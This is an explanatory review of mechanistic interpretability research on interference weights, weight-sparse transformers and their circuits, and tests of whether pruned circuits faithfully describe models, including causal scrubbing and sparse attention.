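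Millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has some virtual weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights for a latent that promotes names of games connected it to apparently unrelated latents. They tried to correct for this by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two latents are active together. The connections then made more sense, but some weights that had been tiny now ranked near the top. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the corrected weights depend on the texts used to measure joint activity, so they no longer describe the model independently of its input.

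Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the problem directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and fitted a transcoder to its MLP. They then calculated all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, and scored them in two ways.

Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

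½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model gives the token. With w = 2 and s = 1, the effectiveness is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0002 when p is 0.0001. A large weight has almost no effect if the rest of the model has already ruled out the token.

A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises when the researchers remove it. If the loss falls, the weight was harmful. In the second case above, if the token is never the right one, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.00009. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

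They found a clear case in how the model completes the chemical name "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model should predict "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top results and "E" rose to second place.

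Effectiveness only partly separates helpful weights from harmful ones. The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the effectiveness range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Helpfulness separates them by definition, but measuring it takes a lot of computation even in a model this small, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others.

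Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, some 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Almost half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so a better way of scoring them would probably not shrink the total much. Turner and colleagues suspect that individual tokens and transcoder latents are the wrong units for a readable description.

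## Training a transformer whose weights are mostly zero

An ordinary transformer can connect every neuron to every dimension of the residual stream, so a transcoder trained on it afterwards picks up interference along with the useful connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections during training instead. They released the work in November 2025, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

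Almost all the weights in a weight-sparse transformer are exactly zero. Researchers can then study the model's own neurons and weights, without a dictionary or a replacement model that has to be checked against the original. The remaining weights may still be hard to interpret, and a small circuit may work differently from the whole model.

### Setting weights to zero during training

The models have the same basic design as GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, which Gao and colleagues call channels. They trained the models on 35 billion tokens of Python code, which they generated with base versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They made ten billion of those tokens simple and repetitive, hoping that interesting circuits would appear even in small models.

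At each training step, AdamW, a standard optimiser, adjusts all the weights. The training program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the program keeps two weights in a matrix of four. If AdamW produces (0.9, −0.02, 0.01, 0.005), the program changes this to (0.9, −0.02, 0, 0). AdamW keeps updating the zeroed weights, so they can become nonzero again. If the next update gives (0.9, −0.015, 0.018, 0), the program keeps the third weight and sets the second to zero.

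At the start of training, every weight is allowed to be nonzero. The number allowed then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models end with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. In the main comparison of model sizes, Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights.

The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. The only dense part of the model is a table that holds, for each token, a score for every token that might come next. Without it, the model would use scarce weights to store common token pairs. The table is easy to interpret because each entry concerns only two tokens.

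The researchers also make the activations sparse, though much less so than the weights. About one value in four stays nonzero wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, writes to it or computes something in between. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

Sparse weights discourage spreading a concept over many channels. If a concept occupies ten channels, every neuron that reads all of it needs ten connections, instead of the one it would need if the concept had its own channel. Sparsity also gives the residual stream natural axes, which it lacks in a dense model, because rotating the stream would require more nonzero weights. For example, a neuron with input weights (1, 0) needs one connection, but after a 45-degree rotation it needs two, with weights of about (0.71, 0.71).

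### Finding a circuit and measuring its size

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to work out from an earlier line whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=". In a third, it has to decide from a file's name whether to open the file for reading or for writing.

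For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, which they describe as a circuit of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

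To find the circuit, the researchers give each node a number between −1 and 1. A positive number keeps the node. A negative number fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation. The same choice applies to every prompt and every token position. The model's weights stay as they are while an optimiser adjusts the nodes' numbers to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

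where c sets how much each extra node costs. Since each node is either in or out, the optimiser relies on an approximate slope, as in JumpReLU training.

The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which a model reaches if it always gives the right token a probability of about 86%. The main measure of interpretability is then the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts over the 20 tasks. Using a geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. For example, circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary mean of 505.

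Pruned circuits are often overconfident or underconfident, so the researchers rescale and shift the final scores before measuring the loss. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### How sparsity and size affect the circuits

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller for any given task loss. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

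Some of the 16-fold gap probably comes from measuring circuit size by counting edges. The pruning method removes nodes, not individual edges, and in a dense model nearly every possible edge between the surviving nodes is present. Ten neurons that read from the same ten channels have 100 input edges in a dense model but might have 20 in a sparse one. A dense circuit can therefore have many more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes. The extra edges would still make the dense circuit harder to read, since somebody has to explain them, but the ratio is not evidence that the dense model uses 16 times as many concepts.

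Making a model sparser while keeping its total size fixed gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. One reason is that each neuron then has fewer connections. For example, 10,000 nonzero weights average ten per row in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, but five per row in a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix. The larger matrix also has more positions where training can place the nonzero weights.

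Longer training did not have the same double benefit. It improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

The average circuits are also much larger than the ones Gao and colleagues chose to explain in detail. In the comparison of model sizes, average circuit size ranged from hundreds to thousands of edges. The researchers picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each, partly to remove leftover nodes by hand.

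### Closing a quotation mark

The smallest of the three circuits closes strings. In a line such as print("hello"), the model's vocabulary treats the round bracket and the quotation mark after it as one token, which comes in a double-quote and a single-quote version. OpenAI describes the circuit in four steps:

1. The embedding marks a double quote in one channel of the residual stream and a single quote in another.
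2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn these into two new channels. The "quote detector" is positive for either kind of quote. The "quote type" channel is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector to find the opening quote, and copies its type to the last position in the text.
4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

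The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To illustrate the attention step with made-up numbers, suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and every other token has a score of 0. A head turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so in a text of ten tokens the opening quote gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or 98% of the weight. If its type is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have a type of 0, the head copies +0.98 or −0.98. In a text of 200 tokens, the opening quote's weight falls to 67%, but the copied value still has the right sign.

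This account treats the head's query, the part of the attention score that comes from the last token, as a constant. Gao and colleagues tested that simplification on all kinds of code, not only the quote task. Fixing the query raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant captures about 82% of what the query contributes.

The circuit's neurons and attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine that the circuit uses. The researchers think this is few enough that someone could have found the circuit by following the weights, without any examples of the task. They also checked whether the nodes keep their meanings on ordinary code. The channel that the attention head writes to does, with positive values inside double-quoted strings, negative values inside single-quoted ones and values near zero elsewhere.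 But the researchers chose this channel as a good example, and not every node in the circuit is as consistent.

### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model must end a list with the correct number of closing brackets, either one or two. A flat list such as [5, 3, 11] needs one, while the last row of a nested list such as [[5, 3], [11, 3]] needs two. The circuit again begins with the embedding, which marks each opening square bracket in three channels.

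An attention head in layer 2 then adds these channels into a single "open bracket" value for each token. Its query is almost zero, so it gives all earlier tokens nearly the same weight and averages the value over the text so far. The head writes this average to one channel of the stream as a measure of nesting depth.

A head in layer 4 turns this measure into a yes-or-no decision using what Gao and colleagues call an attention sink, an extra option that competes with the tokens for the head's attention but adds nothing to the stream. If a token and the sink are the only options, the token gets about 2% of the weight when its score is 4 below the sink's and about 98% when it is 4 above. Deeper nesting raises the tokens' scores, so the head writes a strong signal for two brackets only when the measured depth is high enough.

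This method can fail on longer text because the average also depends on length. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's two brackets average only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model would probably wrongly close the list with one bracket instead of two.

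Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and tested the prediction on the unpruned model. As they added elements to a nested list, the activation of the nesting-depth channel fell and the model began to prefer the wrong ending. The quote circuit is less vulnerable because its answer depends on the sign of a value rather than its size.

They also predicted the opposite mistake, that a stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list would raise the average and make the model treat the list as nested. With the threshold above, two opening brackets in 12 tokens average 0.17, which is just enough. When the researchers put such a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

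These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the pruning test, because they concern inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, and because the whole model could have solved the task another way. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests but does not prove that they count brackets in a similar way, since other methods that rely on averaging would also fail.

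The bracket circuit is much less self-contained than the quote circuit. Its main path uses six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The simple description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues removed these by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate.

The researchers warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the parts they had removed were redundant. For example, layer 3 also writes to the nesting-depth channel, and its contribution closely tracks layer 2's. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004. Layer 3 therefore seems mostly, though not entirely, to amplify what layer 2 computed.

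### Tracking a variable's type

Gao and colleagues only partly explained the last circuit. The input code sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string. Many lines later, "current" appears again, and the model has to continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

The token with the answer, "set()", does not contain the variable's name, so a head that searches for the name would not find that token. The model solves this in two steps. When it reads the first line, a head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position of "set()". When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 searches for an earlier position that carries the same name, finds "set()" and copies the type to the end of the text.

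The description uses seven attention channels, which have 100 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers say this circuit may be hard to understand without examples of the task, and they are more pessimistic about the bracket circuit. Other researchers can examine both circuits in OpenAI's public copy of the model, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*.

### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for weights whose role fits one short description across all text. They removed one MLP weight from one of OpenAI's sparse models, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions that might pick out those places.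 For example, one weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it there leaves a rise of only 0.00005, the function accounts for 87.5% of the weight's effect. A function passed if this recovered at least 75% of the effect and restoring the weight only in the other places recovered at most 25%. The function could apply to at most half of all tokens, and it had to meet these thresholds reliably on ten new samples of text.

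About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the sparse model was trained only on Python code and Pythia on general text. In a better-matched pair of models, both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. The pair comes from Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), which replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but questions whether their circuits match the model's true computations.

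The descriptions can also be more specific than a neuron's label. In OpenAI's model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers of one, two and three digits. The label "detects digits" would leave out this distinction.

Most nonzero weights still have no description that passes. Some may have a clear role that these functions cannot express, since almost all the functions use only the current token and its immediate neighbours. The functions also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The percentages depend on which language model writes the functions, and differ by up to about 30 points on a less strict version of the test, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

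### Bridges to a dense model

These results all concern models trained to be sparse, which nobody uses in practice. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps dense activations to sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse. A bridge is like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

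Each bridge is trained to predict one model's activations from the other's. Training also uses hybrids of the two models. In one kind, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the resulting activations, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. In the other, the sparse model goes first. Both kinds should match the dense model's final prediction. A model with four attention layers and four MLP layers has 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense parts, but training uses only those that switch models once.

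A bridge can then turn a change to one readable channel in the sparse model into a steering vector for the dense model. Suppose the sparse model's quote-type channel is +1 in a double-quoted string and −1 in a single-quoted one, so changing double to single means adding −2. If the decoder maps one unit of this channel to the dense direction (0.3, −0.1, 0.5), the researchers add (−0.6, 0.2, −1) to the dense model's activation, or half of that for a steering strength of 0.5.

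Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model with two tasks. In the quote task, they gave the model a double-quoted string and steered it towards a single quote. The probability that it would close the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the other task, the model should write a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True". They gave it "return True" and steered a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except". The probability of a colon rose less steeply, and they describe this as a partial edit.

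The tests show that the bridges can be used to find directions that affect the dense model in the expected way, but as with any steering vector, this does not show that the dense model normally uses the same circuit. The researchers chose both channels by hand, and an ordinary steering vector, such as a difference in means, might have worked as well. They also found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. This could happen even if the models reached their predictions in different ways.

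### Cost, scale and two ways forward

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The chips that run language models are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so having fewer nonzero weights does not make a model efficient. On an H100, the circuits designed for such blocks do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so the chip must either multiply many zeros or use its slower parts.

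Better software could recover some of the loss. The researchers found that the slower parts are the better choice when fewer than 1% of weights are nonzero. Forcing the zeros into a regular pattern could at most double the speed. But the researchers argue that even custom hardware could not make sparse models match dense ones, because it would need extra wiring space to route each weight to the right place. They conclude that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way.

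Larger models are costly, and the researchers also had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the readability problem as open in November 2026.

Even at the sizes Gao and colleagues studied, some nodes had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may always benefit a model, or that their models may be too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of latents in large SAEs.

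Some nodes are also hard to summarise because their exact value matters. The researchers tested this by restricting each node in a circuit to two values, one high and one low. Many circuits still worked, but one node in the bracket circuit needs at least three values, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made nodes easier to reduce to two values but made circuits larger, so improving one sign of readability can worsen the other.

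Nobody knows whether the method would work for complicated behaviour. In a comment on Gao's announcement, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept in the paper that such circuits would be extremely large and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

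They propose two ways forward. One is to build a series of readable models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, and catalogue the patterns that recur in their circuits. If dense models use the same patterns, researchers would know what to look for in a frontier model. There is still little evidence that they do, mainly that sparse and dense models both fail on long lists and tend to do badly on the same tokens.

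The other is to explain only a small part of a frontier model. Researchers would train a sparse model with bridges on a narrow set of texts that matter for safety, such as cases of deception or refusal. This would need much less computation than covering everything the model can do, but Gao and colleagues have tested bridges on only two simple tasks. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead finds circuits in dense models by splitting their existing weights into sparse factors.

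## Whether the small circuits show what the model does

Gao and colleagues find each circuit by using an optimiser to select which nodes to keep. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 1,000, so the optimiser might find a set that solves the task but works differently from the full model. This concern came from earlier work on image tasks, in which researchers got good performance from networks with random weights just by choosing which parts to keep. In February 2026, Drori tested whether this happens with Gao and colleagues' circuits, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

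### What the replication reproduced

Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model reads "when", a name and an action, and has to continue with "he" or "she". In the two-name task, it has to continue a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun that matches the first name, here "him". In the punctuation task, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark.

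Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. At a given task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both name tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. For example, one node in a punctuation circuit was positive on sentences containing "do you" and negative on those containing "you do".

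Drori made one important change, replacing each deleted node's activation with zero instead of its average because this usually gave much smaller circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and not necessarily neutral. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The failures below may therefore be more severe than those in OpenAI's circuits.

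### Four signs of an invented circuit

Drori first tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which "is" counted as the correct next word after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the correct word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but 30 is very few for something the model never learned to do.

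Another sign came from a circuit for the real pronoun task, whose attention nodes all belong to one head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token because pruning removed all the nodes that would direct its attention. The circuit still works because the remaining nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so their average over the text mostly carries information about the name. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name.

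Some nodes also have different meanings in the pruned circuit and the full model. In a pruned circuit for the two-name task, one node's final activation depends on whether the first name is female, and the node suppresses "him" accordingly. In the full model, the same node's final activation doesn't depend on the first name. Similarly, a node in the punctuation circuit separates questions from statements only after pruning. A label based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for both nodes in the full model.

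The last test used new prompts. Drori pruned the model on the two-name task using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. On these, a circuit can succeed by reading the gender of the first name, or by a shortcut, which is to read the gender of the second name and choose the opposite pronoun. The shortcut fails on "when Mia was at the store, Rita urged", where it gives "him" instead of "her". The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

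Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. A researcher would therefore have attributed different methods to the model depending on the random start.

### How normalisation rescues a tiny circuit

Part of the explanation may be the normalisation layer just before the model scores possible next words. This layer divides the residual stream by its size, so the scores depend only on the stream's direction. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the stream, which makes the stream smaller, and normalisation then magnifies whatever remains.

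Suppose that ten nodes in the full model each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and that everything else adds 24 in a perpendicular direction. The stream then has length 26, and dividing by that length leaves 10/26, or 0.38, in the direction of the right answer. Suppose a circuit keeps two of the ten nodes and only 1.5 of the perpendicular part. Its stream has length 2.5, so the same division leaves 2/2.5, or 0.8. The circuit favours the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model does, even though it keeps only a fifth of the evidence for it.

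Drori blocked this effect by freezing the normalisation. The full model ran first on each batch of text, and the pruned model then had to divide by the full model's values. In the example, the circuit would get only 2/26, or 0.08, and would need more nodes to reach the same loss. Freezing did lead to much larger circuits. In the larger model, with a 3,072-dimensional stream, the circuits also handled same-gender prompts better, but in a model with 1,024 dimensions they handled them worse, which surprised Drori. The pruning settings may explain some of the difference, since Drori tuned them once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs.

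Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning method. The results show that this method can produce small, readable and wrong circuits, but they provide little evidence for or against training models with sparse weights. Drori also expects attribution graphs built with transcoders to be more faithful, because pruning those graphs does not directly optimise the model's performance on the task, but nobody had checked whether they are.

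### What deleting the circuit can show

Gao and colleagues' main defence is the opposite test, in which they deleted only the circuit and performance on the task was ruined. This shows that the nodes matter to the model, but not that they play the same role there as in the circuit. The test would expose the nonsense circuit, because the full model never had that ability and so deletion couldn't remove it. It would be less likely to expose the pronoun circuit with uniform attention. That circuit misdescribes how the head works, but the full model uses the same head, so deleting those nodes would probably still harm performance.

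A circuit can also fail the deletion test and still be in use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Keeping only A preserves the behaviour, and so does keeping only B, so a search for the smallest circuit could return either. Deleting one node changes nothing, because the other still produces the same output. The true description includes both, and researchers can find it by setting A and B separately to values that disagree with the input.

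Real models have many such backups. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore measures how much performance a circuit can support separately from how much the intact model depends on it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Comparing a circuit with random ones is not much help. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but that is to be expected of circuits that a search has selected for their performance.

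The result also depends on what researchers put in place of the deleted parts. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for refusing harmful requests that recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour when the rest of the model received activations from contrasting prompts. Under a harsher ablation, the same circuit pushed the model towards complying. A score that could not go below zero would not have shown this reversal.

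Gao and colleagues accept that using averages as replacement values can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, but argue that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps. That is probably true of a randomly chosen deletion. But an optimiser selects for the exceptions, and Drori's nonsense task shows that it can find them, at least when the replacement value is zero. The better evidence for OpenAI's bracket circuit is that it led to correct predictions of new mistakes in the unpruned model.

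### Deleting parts at random or by attack

One remedy is to remove a different random selection of the parts outside the circuit in each test, instead of removing them all. Suppose a part inside the nonsense circuit adds 5 to the score for "is", and a part outside it subtracts 5. In the full model they cancel. Ordinary pruning always removes the outside part, so the circuit predicts "is". With random removal, the outside part will often stay and cancel the inside one, and the prediction will disappear.

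*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a method that splits a model's weights into simple pieces. For every text, each piece has an importance g between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies the piece by a number m between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed, and the model's predictions should barely change whichever happens. The researchers choose some values of m at random and use an optimiser to find others that damage the predictions as much as possible.

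They give an extreme example of a decomposition that would pass the weaker test. Someone could invent a separate piece for every text in the training data, built only to reproduce the model's output on that text. Deleting all the other pieces would leave the output unchanged, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that wouldn't explain how the model works. The stricter test rules this out by requiring the output to stay the same no matter which of the other pieces are deleted. It should also let researchers combine explanations of individual texts into one that covers many.

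Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters against attacks of increasing length. They measured the damage to the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Pieces that the method had marked as unimportant could therefore still severely damage the predictions if an attacker combined them carefully.

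Nobody knows how strong an attack an explanation should have to withstand. A strong enough attacker can combine the small interference in unused parts of a model until it changes the output, so even a good explanation would fail the test. Bushnaq and colleagues limit the attacker in their evaluation by making it use the same setting for each piece across a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit the noise in each text separately. They suggest asking whether an explanation holds up under the deletions that researchers would realistically make.

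### Causal scrubbing

A more demanding test, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), starts from a precise hypothesis about what each part of a model represents. Take the claim that one channel carries the type of an opening quotation mark and that nothing else matters for closing the string. If the claim is true, researchers can make two kinds of replacement without harming the model:

- On a prompt with a double quote, the channel can take its activation from any other prompt with a double quote.
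- Every part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant can take its activation from any prompt at all.

The procedure makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output to the tokens, and then measures how much of the original performance remains. Because the replacements come from real prompts, each part keeps its usual range of values. Replacing a part with its average can give it a value it never normally takes. For example, if an irrelevant channel is always 1 or −1, its average is 0.

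Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A partly detailed hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance. The full hypothesis recovered only 72%, so some of its details were wrong or missing. Redwood also studied how a two-layer model continues repeated text, such as predicting "Sally" after "Aunt" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier. The simple hypothesis, that a head matches the current token to an earlier copy and predicts the token that followed it, recovered only 35%. Revising the hypothesis so that the head compares three tokens in a row, along with several other corrections, raised this to 86%.

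Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". In early experiments, they found it much harder to keep circuits working when irrelevant nodes took random real values than when they took their averages. The other kind of replacement also fails on some tasks, because a node's exact value can matter. They think full confidence requires some version of causal scrubbing. Drori agrees that the idea is promising but thinks it may be too strict.

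A wrong hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. The test can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the test data. On Drori's opposite-gender prompts, "the first name is male" and "the second name is female" are true of exactly the same texts, so either label for a node would pass unless the hypothesis also specified which name the node depends on. The test can also miss a part of the model that counteracts the main mechanism, because removing it may improve performance on the chosen texts.

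Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later wrote that it is annoying to implement and that it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks is accurate. The results helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research. He now recommends judging methods by their performance on practical tasks, since he doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of realistic models. Another researcher replied that the method had confirmed some explanations of very small models, including a model that does modular arithmetic.

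### Testing weights instead of circuits

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's July 2026 study of single weights avoids one of these problems by never assembling a circuit. They remove one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, so the pruning tricks that Drori found can't arise.

But picking the best of up to 100 functions for each weight is also a search, and the winner may fit one sample of text by luck. A function that applied to a random 40% of tokens would recover about 40% of the weight's effect, well short of the 75% needed to pass, but noisy measurements can push a poor function over that threshold. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore retested each function on new text. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

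| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's sparse model has fewer than twice as many passing weights as the dense one on the text used to write the functions, but more than six times as many on the strictest test. Much of the apparent readability of dense weights came from the choice of text. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights remained when the sample changed, compared with 47% in Pythia.

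The readable share in sparse models is less clear than the gap. The paper's abstract gives 12–31%, which matches none of the columns above. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35%, which matches the test on one new sample. The strictest test supports only about 10–15% overall, and roughly a quarter among the weights whose removal hurts the sparse models most.

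The study also examined a weight in OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit that stops the model from closing a string too early. The best description scored −0.98 when functions could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83, above the threshold of 0.75, when functions could also use the eight preceding tokens. At least this part of the circuit has a describable role in ordinary code as well as in the task researchers used to find it.

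Like the digit neuron in OpenAI's model, one neuron in Drori's sparse model has input weights that do different jobs. It is active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Among its 20 most influential input weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found six that raise its activity on such verbs and three that lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed". Not all 20 descriptions passed the test. The new samples also came from the same kind of text as the original, so the descriptions may not hold on other kinds of text.

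## Sparsity in attention, activations, experts and factored weights

Training a transformer with few nonzero weights takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to get readable parts with less. Some fine-tune an existing model so that its attention heads pass on less information. Others limit how many neurons or experts are active at once, which developers already do to save computation. Researchers can also leave a trained model unchanged and rewrite its weights as a sum of simpler pieces.

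### Closing most attention connections

An ordinary attention head gives every earlier token some weight, however small, so information can flow between any two positions. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to each pair of tokens. The gate from token j to token i is open with probability

σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the vectors that the head already uses to compute attention scores, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the first gate is open. The head then passes on 0.9 times the first token's value vector and nothing from the other two.

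An open gate leaves ordinary attention unchanged, so the method can start from a model's existing weights. Fine-tuning then minimises

expected number of open gates + λ × (prediction loss − target loss)

The training program raises λ when the loss is above the target and lowers it when the loss is below. It therefore keeps closing gates until the predictions start to get worse.

The researchers set the target losses slightly above the original ones, at 3.50 for GPT-2 (originally 3.48) and 2.29 for the open model OLMo-7B (originally 2.25). Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, with only 0.22% of attention connections open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. The GPT-2 texts were 64 tokens long, so each head had fewer than ten open connections per text on average.

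To measure circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the model's preference for the right answer, then kept the top-ranked heads until they accounted for 90% of that preference. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, and the sparse version needed 9. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The number of heads is better evidence of simplicity, because a model with over 99% of its connections closed is likely to have few connections in any circuit.

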